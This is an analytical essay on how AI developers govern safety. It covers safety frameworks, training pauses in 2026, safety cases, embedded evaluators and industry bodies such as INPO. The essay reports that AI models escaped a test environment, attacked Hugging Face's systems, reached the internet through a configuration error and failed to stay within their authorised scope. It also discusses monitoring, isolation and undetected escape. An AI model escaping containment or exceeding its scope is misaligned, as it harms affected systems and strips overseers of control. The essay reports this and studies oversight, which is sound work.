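A company's leaders can also change the framework itself, so a rule restrains them only as long as they choose to keep it. Google DeepMind published its first version in May 2024 and had revised it three times by April 2026, reaching version 3.1, according to its *Frontier safety*. Frequent revision is reasonable because the field changes fast and an outdated rule can be worse than none.

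The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, tied each level of model ability to a set of required safeguards. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a LessWrong forum discussion, quotes the company's statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. In February 2026 the company published *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

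Anthropic's main reason was that stopping alone might not make anyone safer. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that the company didn't think it would help anyone if it stopped training models.

Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told the same magazine that he understood the change but saw it as a bad sign about the state of safety work. He also worried that without a fixed point where a company must stop, danger could build up gradually without any single step causing alarm.

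The new policy relies on a distinction between overall risk, which is the total danger from all companies' AI models, and marginal risk, which is what one company's decision adds to it. Suppose existing models create a 10% chance of a severe attack next year, and a new model would raise this overall risk to 10.5%. The marginal risk is only half a percentage point, which the company may decide is acceptable. If five companies reason the same way about similar models, they could together add 2.5 points even though none of them made a decision it considers dangerous.

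Anthropic has kept some checks on this reasoning. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve any decision to go ahead that rests partly on marginal risk. Anthropic can also use its Risk Reports to announce that it thinks the industry's overall risk is unacceptably high, even if it carries on itself. This is a form of progress reporting in which the company promises to explain its decision where it previously promised to stop, so it is closer to "comply or explain" than to a release gate.

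The value of the approval depends on how independent the approvers are. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion doubted that the trust would provide a meaningful check in practice, based on its legal powers rather than its record.

Two pauses later in 2026 complicate the company's argument. OpenAI paused some of its training in August without any agreement that rivals would do the same. Anthropic itself delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and told TechCrunch that the decision was independent of any safety incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). So a developer can evidently pause briefly on its own, and dropping the pledge didn't mean that Anthropic would never slow down. But neither pause was the open-ended stop that the old policy might have required, and leaders can cut short a voluntary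 pause more easily than one they have promised.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was also revising its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. OpenAI said it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current framework, which suggests stricter rules. But companies have the strongest reasons to loosen a threshold when one of their models is about to cross it.

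The Frontier Governance Framework limits this freedom a little. Seven kinds of people can propose changes to it, including the Safety Advisory Group, the chief information security officer and the general counsel, and the legal department runs the process. So can the "Head of Preparedness", although OpenAI has reportedly dissolved the Preparedness team. The company presents material changes to the board committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight", which sounds more like informing them than asking permission. It then publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days of the update. In principle, it could launch a model under a new rule before telling the public about the change.

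A company could close this gap by applying a looser rule only to models whose training starts after it has published the change. The leaders could still rewrite the framework, but they couldn't do it to get a model already in training approved for launch.

### Promised resources and a skipped approval

Two older disputes show how little formal arrangements can mean if a safety team lacks resources or nobody waits for its approval.

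In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to find ways for people to control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* then reported, citing several unnamed people, that the team had never received the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

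Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. He and Greg Brockman, the company's president, defended its record on safety. Their reply didn't settle how much computing power the team had received. OpenAI broke up the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups.

The wording of OpenAI's promise made it hard to check. The company promised 20% of a fixed amount of computing power, which would become a smaller share of the total as the company acquired more. If its computing power had tripled every year, the promised amount would have been under 7% of the total after one year and about 2% after two. The promise also covered four years without a published timetable, so OpenAI could have delivered very little in the first year and still claimed to be on course. A safety team negotiating for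 resources should ask for a share of current capacity each quarter and for the right to publish what it received.

In August 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Only people who control budgets and staffing can make a change of that size, and it probably did more for security than written guidance could have. The number doesn't show how long the engineers will stay in that work. It also includes work on reliability and privacy, which matter to customers, so it is weaker evidence of how much the company would give up for safety alone.

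The other dispute was about a joint OpenAI and Microsoft safety board that was supposed to approve major releases of OpenAI's models. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* that Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 in India in 2022 without waiting for the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4. After the article appeared, it confirmed that its search engine Bing had briefly used an early version of the model, and that the board hadn't reviewed the test beforehand.

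Releases formally needed the board's approval, but the software evidently allowed a test to begin without it. The case shows that a team could bypass the board, but not how often this happened or whether the test harmed anyone. The public found out about a year and a half later from someone who had left.

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. In September, after a 90-day review, it announced that it would make the committee an independent committee of the board and gave it the authority to delay launches. The timing suggests that public criticism had some effect, but OpenAI presented the change as the result of its own review.

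### The August 2026 pause

OpenAI's decisions in the second half of 2026 are better documented than its earlier ones, but its deliberations are still private. Reinforcement learning, mentioned below, is a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and the developer's software rewards good results.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's models break out of a test environment and attack the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. OpenAI immediately restricts some research |
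| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it can't rule out critical cyber capabilities in an unreleased model, Astra, and pauses work on it that doesn't meet new security requirements |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and is keeping its largest planned run on hold |
| 20 September | A model in training gets limited access to the internet. OpenAI stops training and evaluating its most capable models |
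| 28 September | Reuters reports that OpenAI has shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI proposes safety cases for training |
| 1 October | Training resumes, without internet access |
| 18 November | OpenAI describes safety reviews that a model has to pass before each new stage |

The July incident and results from evaluations of Astra led up to the August pause. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that these results and expert assessments led the company to conclude, the night before the pause, that it couldn't rule out the Critical level. OpenAI said that Astra wasn't involved in the July attack.

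In *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, Forlini (2026) reported that OpenAI had "determined" that Astra was a critical risk and that its framework had committed it to pause. OpenAI's own wording was more cautious about whether Astra was a critical risk. The framework requires sufficient safeguards during development, which amounts to a pause only if those safeguards are missing. Axios described the requirement in much the same way in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), reporting that OpenAI had to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

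The rule therefore seems to explain the restrictions on Astra better than the wider pause. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to deploy while it tested its research environments and extended its monitoring. The company may have interpreted its framework as requiring this, or its leaders may have decided to go beyond it. On X, Altman said they had always promised to act if they felt that models' abilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). His wording suggests that the pause was a judgement rather than the automatic result of a threshold.

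Neither of OpenAI's August posts says who recommended the pause or who approved it. Both are credited to "OpenAI", and neither mentions the Safety Advisory Group or the board committee. Most likely, the group made a recommendation and the leadership decided, which is the normal process under the framework. But the chief executive or the research leaders may have acted first, with the formal advice following.

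Immediately after the attack, before any outside pressure over it, OpenAI restricted research in which models could run code or use tools with internet access. Prominent safety experts later signed a public letter calling for countries to coordinate the pace of development, and Forlini noticed that OpenAI's talk of "pacing" echoed it. The letter may have affected how the company described the pause, or even how long it lasted, but probably not why it began restricting research. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". This is hard to accept entirely, since the company named the incident in its own post as one of two developments that had made the work more urgent.

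The pause led OpenAI to isolate its test environments more strictly, cut more of them off from the internet, and require monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tool-using evaluations of models above a certain level of ability. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Few safety teams could have won these changes by persuasion, but the incident had made doing nothing riskier, as a poor safety record does for a construction company.

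OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*, and began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on 3 September. Axios reported that Anthropic, by contrast, had seen no need for a pause on its own most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Both companies could have been right, because their models and safeguards differed, but outsiders had no common standard for checking either company.

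### The release that OpenAI held back

The September decision was closer to the case of the Thursday launch, because OpenAI had a finished model, a release planned for October and a bad test result. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Staying within scope means, for instance, that an assistant asked to tidy one folder doesn't change files elsewhere. OpenAI shelved the release, and in November it named the model as an example of one it was holding back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

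Alignment tests contributed to stopping this launch, but that doesn't prove they can stop one on their own. OpenAI hasn't published who recommended holding the model back, how strongly the product side objected, or what score would have been good enough. Outsiders can't tell whether the model failed a fixed threshold or whether senior people looked at the results and felt uneasy.

The timing may also have influenced the decision. On 20 September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to reach the internet. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The report about GPT-6.1 Astra appeared during that stop. The tests may have taken place before the incident, and the incident may have involved a different model, so the order of events doesn't show that one caused the other. Still, OpenAI's leaders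 had just stopped training for the second time in three months, and they would have found it hard to defend releasing a model known to exceed its instructions.

OpenAI may also have given up less than it seemed by holding the model back, because it had started to release GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier and still had a new flagship to sell. A bad result for a model that the company badly needed, in a year with few other releases, would be a better test of the alignment team's influence.

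The September incident is mixed evidence on whether the August reforms worked. The isolation OpenAI had strengthened failed in at least one place, but OpenAI said its monitoring detected the problem, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The company then stopped far more than the one affected run.

### Safety cases as a condition for training

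On 28 September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The aviation and nuclear industries have long used them. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. Its first guidelines covered technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents.

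The value of a safety case depends on its weakest assumption. Suppose a developer argues that a model has a 1% chance of escaping its test environment during a run, and that monitors would miss 5% of escapes. If the test environment and the monitors fail independently, the chance of an undetected escape is 0.05%. If the same flaw defeats both, the chance could be as high as 1%, twenty times greater. A reviewer should spend more time on whether the failures are independent than on the two percentages, and needs enough technical knowledge to find a shared flaw.

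Within two months, parts of the proposal had become company practice. Raj (2026) reported in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every OpenAI research job in which a model acts as an agent must now be linked to an approved safety case. Each job has an identifier, and before producing any output, the software that runs the models checks whether the job still has permission to run. If the checking service fails, the models stop. In the India test, the gate had instead depended on people remembering to wait for approval.

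OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) adds safety reviews before a model moves from research to employee use and before its public release. Decisions at each stage "may be reviewed with" the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee. The word "may" leaves open who approves a decision when the group isn't involved.

That matters most for the research jobs, because there could be too many for specialists to read every safety case. Managers could approve cases that follow a standard pattern and send only the unusual ones to specialists.

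Outside pressure grew during the same weeks. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general said that the July attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, and accused the company of a culture that puts growth and speed before safety. OpenAI can contest these allegations in court. The lawsuit came too late to explain the August pause or the September proposal, but it gives the company's leaders another reason to keep the new rules.

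### Resigning and warning the public

When a specialist's advice fails and she has no right left to escalate, she can resign and say why. People take such warnings seriously partly because someone who gives up a well-paid job probably means what she says. But she also gives up her access to information and her chance to influence the next decision. If one of the AI company's six specialists resigns, the other five have eight teams each to look after, and the product head may find the next launch easier.

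The departures of 2024 had some results. Leike's criticism led Altman to admit publicly that there was more to do, but the team for which Leike had sought more computing power no longer existed. Kokotajlo had refused to sign an exit agreement barring him from criticising the company. After the news site Vox reported on these agreements, OpenAI said it would release former employees from them. Kokotajlo's account of the India test then led Microsoft to correct its denial.

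Kokotajlo's claim was specific enough that Microsoft could check its records to see whether the safety board had approved the test. More general warnings are harder to act on. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned and published a letter saying that "the world is in peril" from AI and other crises. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. The letter attracted a lot of attention but didn't identify a decision the company should reverse.

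Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause about two weeks later. No public evidence connects the two events, and the company must have been working on the new policy for some time. His letter may have influenced colleagues or legislators in ways nobody can measure. But people who resign hoping to change a company's practice have a better chance if they name the rule, the date and the person who could still fix the problem, without disclosing details that would help an attacker.

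## Standards shared between AI developers

When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, it argued that stopping alone would let less careful companies set the pace. A standard that all leading developers followed would address that concern, but someone would have to get competitors to adopt it.

A body that spans several companies has much the same tools as the six-person safety team. It can publish guidance, bring together a contact from each company, and compare their progress. It can rarely order the companies to do anything, because they usually fund it and sit on its board.

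### Colleagues and competitors

Rivalry makes a shared standard harder to keep. Suppose two developers each think a five-day safety test is worth ten days of delay. If both test, each comes out five days ahead, and if neither does, neither gains anything. If only one tests, the other takes customers from it, a gain worth ten days to the one that skips and a loss of ten days to the one that tests. Yet each does better by skipping, whatever the other does, because it gains ten days instead of five if its rival tests and avoids a five-day loss if its rival doesn't.

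Both companies would therefore sign the standard but have a reason to break it. A penalty solves the problem if it sets a violator back by more than five days on average. If checks catch only half the violations, the penalty must be equivalent to a delay of more than ten days. The forty teams inside one company face a milder version of the problem because they share a chief executive and mostly sell different products.

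Competitors also keep secrets from each other, and the information an outsider needs to judge a model's safety, such as how the company trained it, is often what rivals most want to know. Competition law often restricts the penalties that companies can impose on each other for breaking a collective agreement, according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), a study of the chemical industry. An agreement between AI developers to delay their releases might also look like an agreement to limit supply.

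Finally, a developer can resign from an association or never join, whereas a product head who dislikes the misuse standard can't take her team out of the company. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, which tempts each company to leave the effort to the others.

### Responsible Care

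Nash compared the environmental codes of trade associations and found that the codes had appeared only in industries that the public and government thought were unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the American chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. The accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, damaged the reputation of every chemical company. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members made most of the industry's output, created the Responsible Care programme.

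Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes mostly covered companies' actions rather than their results. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but didn't specify how much, so a company could comply by redesigning a production process or by using less office paper. Each company rated its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the rating.

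The association's only formal sanction was expulsion, and it hadn't expelled anyone for failing to follow the codes when King and Lenox studied it. One of its board members called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association relied on meetings where companies that were doing well could put pressure on those that weren't.

King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. American factories have to report their emissions of toxic chemicals to the government, and the researchers used these reports to follow 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each facility and year, they then calculated

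relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions expected for a facility of that size in that part of the industry

and averaged the results for each company, giving larger facilities more weight. A company had improved if this number fell from one year to the next.

Companies with high emissions for their size and sector were more likely to be members of the programme. They had more to gain from its advice and good reputation. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members.

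That difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, but this test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. They therefore didn't establish that Responsible Care slowed companies' improvement, though they found no sign that membership sped it up.

The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990 non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at about their old pace. One possible reason is that the programme drew outsiders' attention to the companies that hadn't joined. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier. The study measured only emissions, although the codes also covered areas such as emergency planning and workers' health.

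King and Lenox thought the programme could work as a smoke screen. Each company would otherwise have responded to public pressure in its own way, and outsiders could have used the differences to identify the worst, but the programme gave them all the same badge. Cunningham's *Policing Pollution* (1994), a report for an Australian research council, had already identified similar weaknesses.

The association did change the programme. Its defenders told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme that third parties verified. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving Responsible Care. He has an interest in that claim, and the association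 had begun moving towards outside verification before the paper came out. Still, this is a fairly good example of an unflattering comparison that helped change a standard. The comparison was possible only because the law required both members and non-members to publish their emissions.

### INPO

American nuclear operators gave their own association much more power. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the industry's regulator, describes the decision as unusual. According to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, the operators oversaw INPO but gave it "ample authority to bring pressure for change on individual members".

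INPO's staff, along with engineers borrowed from other operators, inspect every American reactor about every two years, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. If they find a serious enough gap, they write a formal "area for improvement" that sets out its causes, and then work with the plant to close it, according to an INPO executive in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). The visiting engineers also take ideas back to their own plants.

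The operator's chief executive hears the results in person. Each year INPO also holds a closed session where chief executives see a ranking from best to worst, according to the Reliabilityweb trade article *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. One executive told Claims Journal (2010), "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately." Most scorecards inside companies reach people well below the chief executive.

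He had reasons besides embarrassment. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, if an operator doesn't respond, INPO can take the problem to the company's board, executives may be replaced, and the pressure can lead to a shutdown. A poor rating also affects insurance premiums, and Ellis, a former head of INPO, counts this among the reasons the system works.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has the backing of a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown the NRC its own assessment of an operator, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. They quote a description of the regulator as a "gorilla in the closet". INPO also needed time to build its influence. Some members challenged it during its first five years, and it gained more authority after senior executives reviewed it.

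The main study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* by the political scientist Joseph Rees, credits it with a large part in transforming safety at American plants. The title refers to the operators' belief that an accident at any one of them would hurt them all. However, nobody can measure INPO's contribution the way King and Lenox measured Responsible Care's. Every American nuclear operator belonged to INPO, so there were no non-members for comparison, and the NRC tightened its own rules after the same accident that led to INPO's founding. INPO also keeps its reports confidential, which probably makes operators more candid but means the public has to take INPO's word for much of what it achieves.

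An INPO for AI would have a harder job than the original. Regulation had reduced competition between nuclear operators, so they lost little by telling each other how they had fixed a valve, whereas an AI developer that explains how it fixed a model may help a rival compete with it. But AI developers, like nuclear operators, depend on each other to some extent, because an incident at one can draw regulators and journalists to all the others.

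### Step Change in Safety

Companies in the British offshore oil and gas industry work together through a body called Step Change in Safety. Each company has a contact person, called a focal point, who connects its employees with the central support team.

Step Change in Safety's *Focal Point Charter* is unusually specific about this job. A focal point serves for at least two years, attends all the network's meetings, answers requests promptly, and tells the right people in the company every quarter what the body is working on. She also maintains a notice board and encourages colleagues to register on the body's website, with a target of 30% of the workforce. Before leaving the role, she must give written notice and hand over to her successor in a session that includes the central coordinator.

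This deals sensibly with the turnover that weakens networks of champions, and AI developers could copy it with very little effort. But like a champion who only attends meetings, a focal point could do everything in the charter without changing how anyone works.

Step Change in Safety's charter includes no sanction for companies that ignore its advice. By law, though, an operator may not run an offshore installation in British waters until the regulator has accepted its safety case, and inspectors can stop dangerous work. Because the regulator deals with companies that don't meet the legal minimum, Step Change in Safety can concentrate on spreading good ideas.

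### The Frontier Model Forum

The nearest equivalent for AI is the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry non-profit. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It publishes guidance, including a series of technical reports on safety frameworks that began in April 2025, and has paid for outside research through a safety fund.

In March 2025 all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about dangers specific to advanced AI. Their experts and lawyers had spent the previous year working out what it should cover, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three kinds of information: weaknesses in models or their safeguards, threats such as likely attackers and their methods, and "capabilities of concern",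 such as a new ability to help with biological weapons. For example, if one developer finds that a trick gets dangerous answers from its model, the others can test whether it works on theirs.

In February 2026 the organisation reported in its *Progress Update* that it had put the system into operation. Outsiders can't easily check how often members warn each other or what they change as a result.

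The agreement is voluntary, and the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) distinguishes it from a duty to report incidents to the government. Its May 2026 issue brief argues that combining the two could produce a system too broad for anyone to act on or too narrow for proper oversight. This is a good argument for having two separate systems. An engineer may warn a rival company about a new attack sooner if her message doesn't also go to a regulator. But a company that shares what it likes with competitors hasn't told the public what went wrong.

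Members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) cooperate most easily when they have a common commercial interest. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have used the FMF to exchange information about competitors, many of them Chinese, that copy their models by training new ones on the models' answers. This shows that the companies can share sensitive information quickly, but it is little evidence of whether they would tell each other that one of their own models had failed a safety test.

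### The Seoul commitments

Governments have also persuaded developers to make promises together. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more signed later. They agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. They also agreed to define thresholds for severe risks and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. Finally, they promised to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources to this work, and a safety team could cite that promise when asking for a larger budget.

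METR lists twelve developers that have published a framework, all of them among the twenty companies that signed the commitments. By that count, 60% of the signatories kept their promise to publish one, which is the easiest promise to check. Some of the other eight may have published something that METR didn't count.

The promises about conduct are harder to judge. In August 2025 sixty British politicians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments because it had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March and published details of its safety testing only weeks later. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments. Nobody was responsible for deciding who was right, and a ruling against Google would have carried no penalty. The promise not to develop a model whose risks are too high is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's 2026 decision to continue development in some cases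 if its competitors do.

### Public rankings

Outsiders can compare developers if no official body does. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which independent experts grade companies in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, and governance. The table gives the overall grades of the five companies based in the United States or Britain that appeared in the first three editions.

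| Developer | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |

All five companies had a better grade in December 2025 than a year earlier, and no grade fell during that year. But the institute used 42 indicators in the first edition, 33 in the second and 35 in the third, and as with the UN's scorecard, a grade can change because the test changed. New laws and public criticism also pushed companies in the same direction, so the grades can't show that the index improved anyone's conduct.

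The Future of Life Institute has probably improved disclosure a little by sending companies a questionnaire and publishing their answers. Readers can at least see which questions a company would rather not answer. In the answers published in 2025, OpenAI named the government institutes and private laboratories that had tested its o3 model before release. Another answer mentions outside organisations that the respondent declined to identify.

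A more basic limitation of the index is that the experts who grade AI developers depend mostly on what the companies choose to publish. A careful company that discloses little might therefore score lower than a less careful one that discloses more. King and Lenox could compare chemical companies because each had to report its emissions in the same way.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders would learn more if they could work inside the companies. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to bring in independent evaluators with about the same access as employees. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

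Anthropic went further on 15 October, when it announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems similar to what its own risk assessment teams have. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access.

| Tier | Evaluator | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
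| First | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | What it needs for one narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Second | None announced | More information | Its findings, without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions |
| Third | METR | Roughly what an employee can see | Much the same as in the second tier |

Even METR can't see customers' data, legally privileged material or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic can make METR remove information in narrow categories they agreed in advance, but METR may say publicly that it thinks a redaction was unjustified, which gives Anthropic a reason to redact sparingly. The terms seem to have improved during negotiations. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish.

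Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators place examiners permanently inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The comparison makes METR's position look stronger than it is. A bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, and they work for an agency that can punish it. METR can only look, advise and publish, so it is in effect an advisory team employed by another organization.

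Having a different employer does help. A METR researcher doesn't lose her job if the launch slips, and she has a right to publish that the six specialists in the example company lack. Some evaluators are less separate. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic first named the consultancy Accenture as an embedded evaluator and will pay for its work. Anthropic and Accenture had already been running a joint business group since December 2025. Other evaluators published an open letter arguing that nobody should evaluate a developer while doing other significant business with it. They have a commercial interest in that rule, but the example of NASA's safety staff shows why it makes sense.

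OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will place six people at OpenAI for four months to test whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will examine the quality of its alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside its models.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. They are short pilots, the evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. He is right about the gap, since OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assignment was narrower than METR had proposed. Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement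 or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

Evaluators also depend on staff who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but other employees may now hesitate to answer evaluators' questions. The company could reduce that fear by listing in writing what employees are free to discuss. Private interviews with staff, which METR has requested, would also help.

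More access won't solve every problem. Evaluators who work on site with a login still have to work out whether test results apply outside the situations tested. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that this is very hard to know.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary.

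The AI Responsibility Accord has four layers. Each company is to have internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, an internal team that makes sure the controls work and fixes them if they don't, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the controls are meant to stop models from helping with cyber, biological and chemical attacks and from getting into systems they shouldn't.

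The second and fourth layers, the internal team and the board committee, could matter most for internal safety staff. A team that the chief executive has promised to the president is harder to abolish in a bad quarter, and it can take disputes to the board committee. But the accord doesn't give the team authority to stop a release or require the committee to hear from it directly.

By early December the signatories had agreed on deadlines, but none had arrived. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that by 31 December 2026 the companies would form their internal teams, hire their auditors and announce a process for internal controls. By 31 January 2027 they would have minimum standards for those controls and would "aim to" have their board committees meet to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).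 OpenAI presented its November agreements with evaluators as a way to meet the accord. Several of the companies already had safety teams and board committees, so they could satisfy much of the accord by describing what they already had. In February, a better test will be whether any company has made a change that people can identify.

The accord has a weaker threat behind it than INPO had, and a company that expects no law has less to fear from ignoring a promise. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the government was considering giving the accord legal force. But on the day of the signing, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

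### How law gives a voluntary standard force

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that make general-purpose AI models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to fulfil them. Signing the code is voluntary. Companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show this another way. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the Act still binds both companies.

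The safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers the most capable models, and its section on responsibility includes measures that an internal safety team would probably want. Signatories must say who manages each severe risk, who supports and monitors that work, and who independently checks it. They must give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and tell employees about their policy for protecting whistleblowers. Signatories must also report any serious cybersecurity breach involving a model to the authorities within five days.

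California's SB 53, which came into force in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and explain how they make sure people follow it. Developers can mostly choose what the framework contains, but the state can fine them for breaking it once it is published. If they change it significantly, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

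New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, resembles California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. The office should get to know the companies better than a court could, since a court sees them only after something has gone wrong.

California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion earns in about 26 minutes. The EU can fine the same company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or $600 million, which is about eleven days of revenue. California's law probably relies more on embarrassment and on the evidence companies have to hand over than on the fine.

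Punishing a company for breaking its own framework also gives it a reason to promise less. A commitment such as "We will not release a model that gives dangerous help in more than 1% of tests" is easy to enforce, so a cautious lawyer would suggest "we will take appropriate steps" instead. The EU's approach weakens this incentive because its code specifies what a framework must cover, though companies still set many of their own thresholds.

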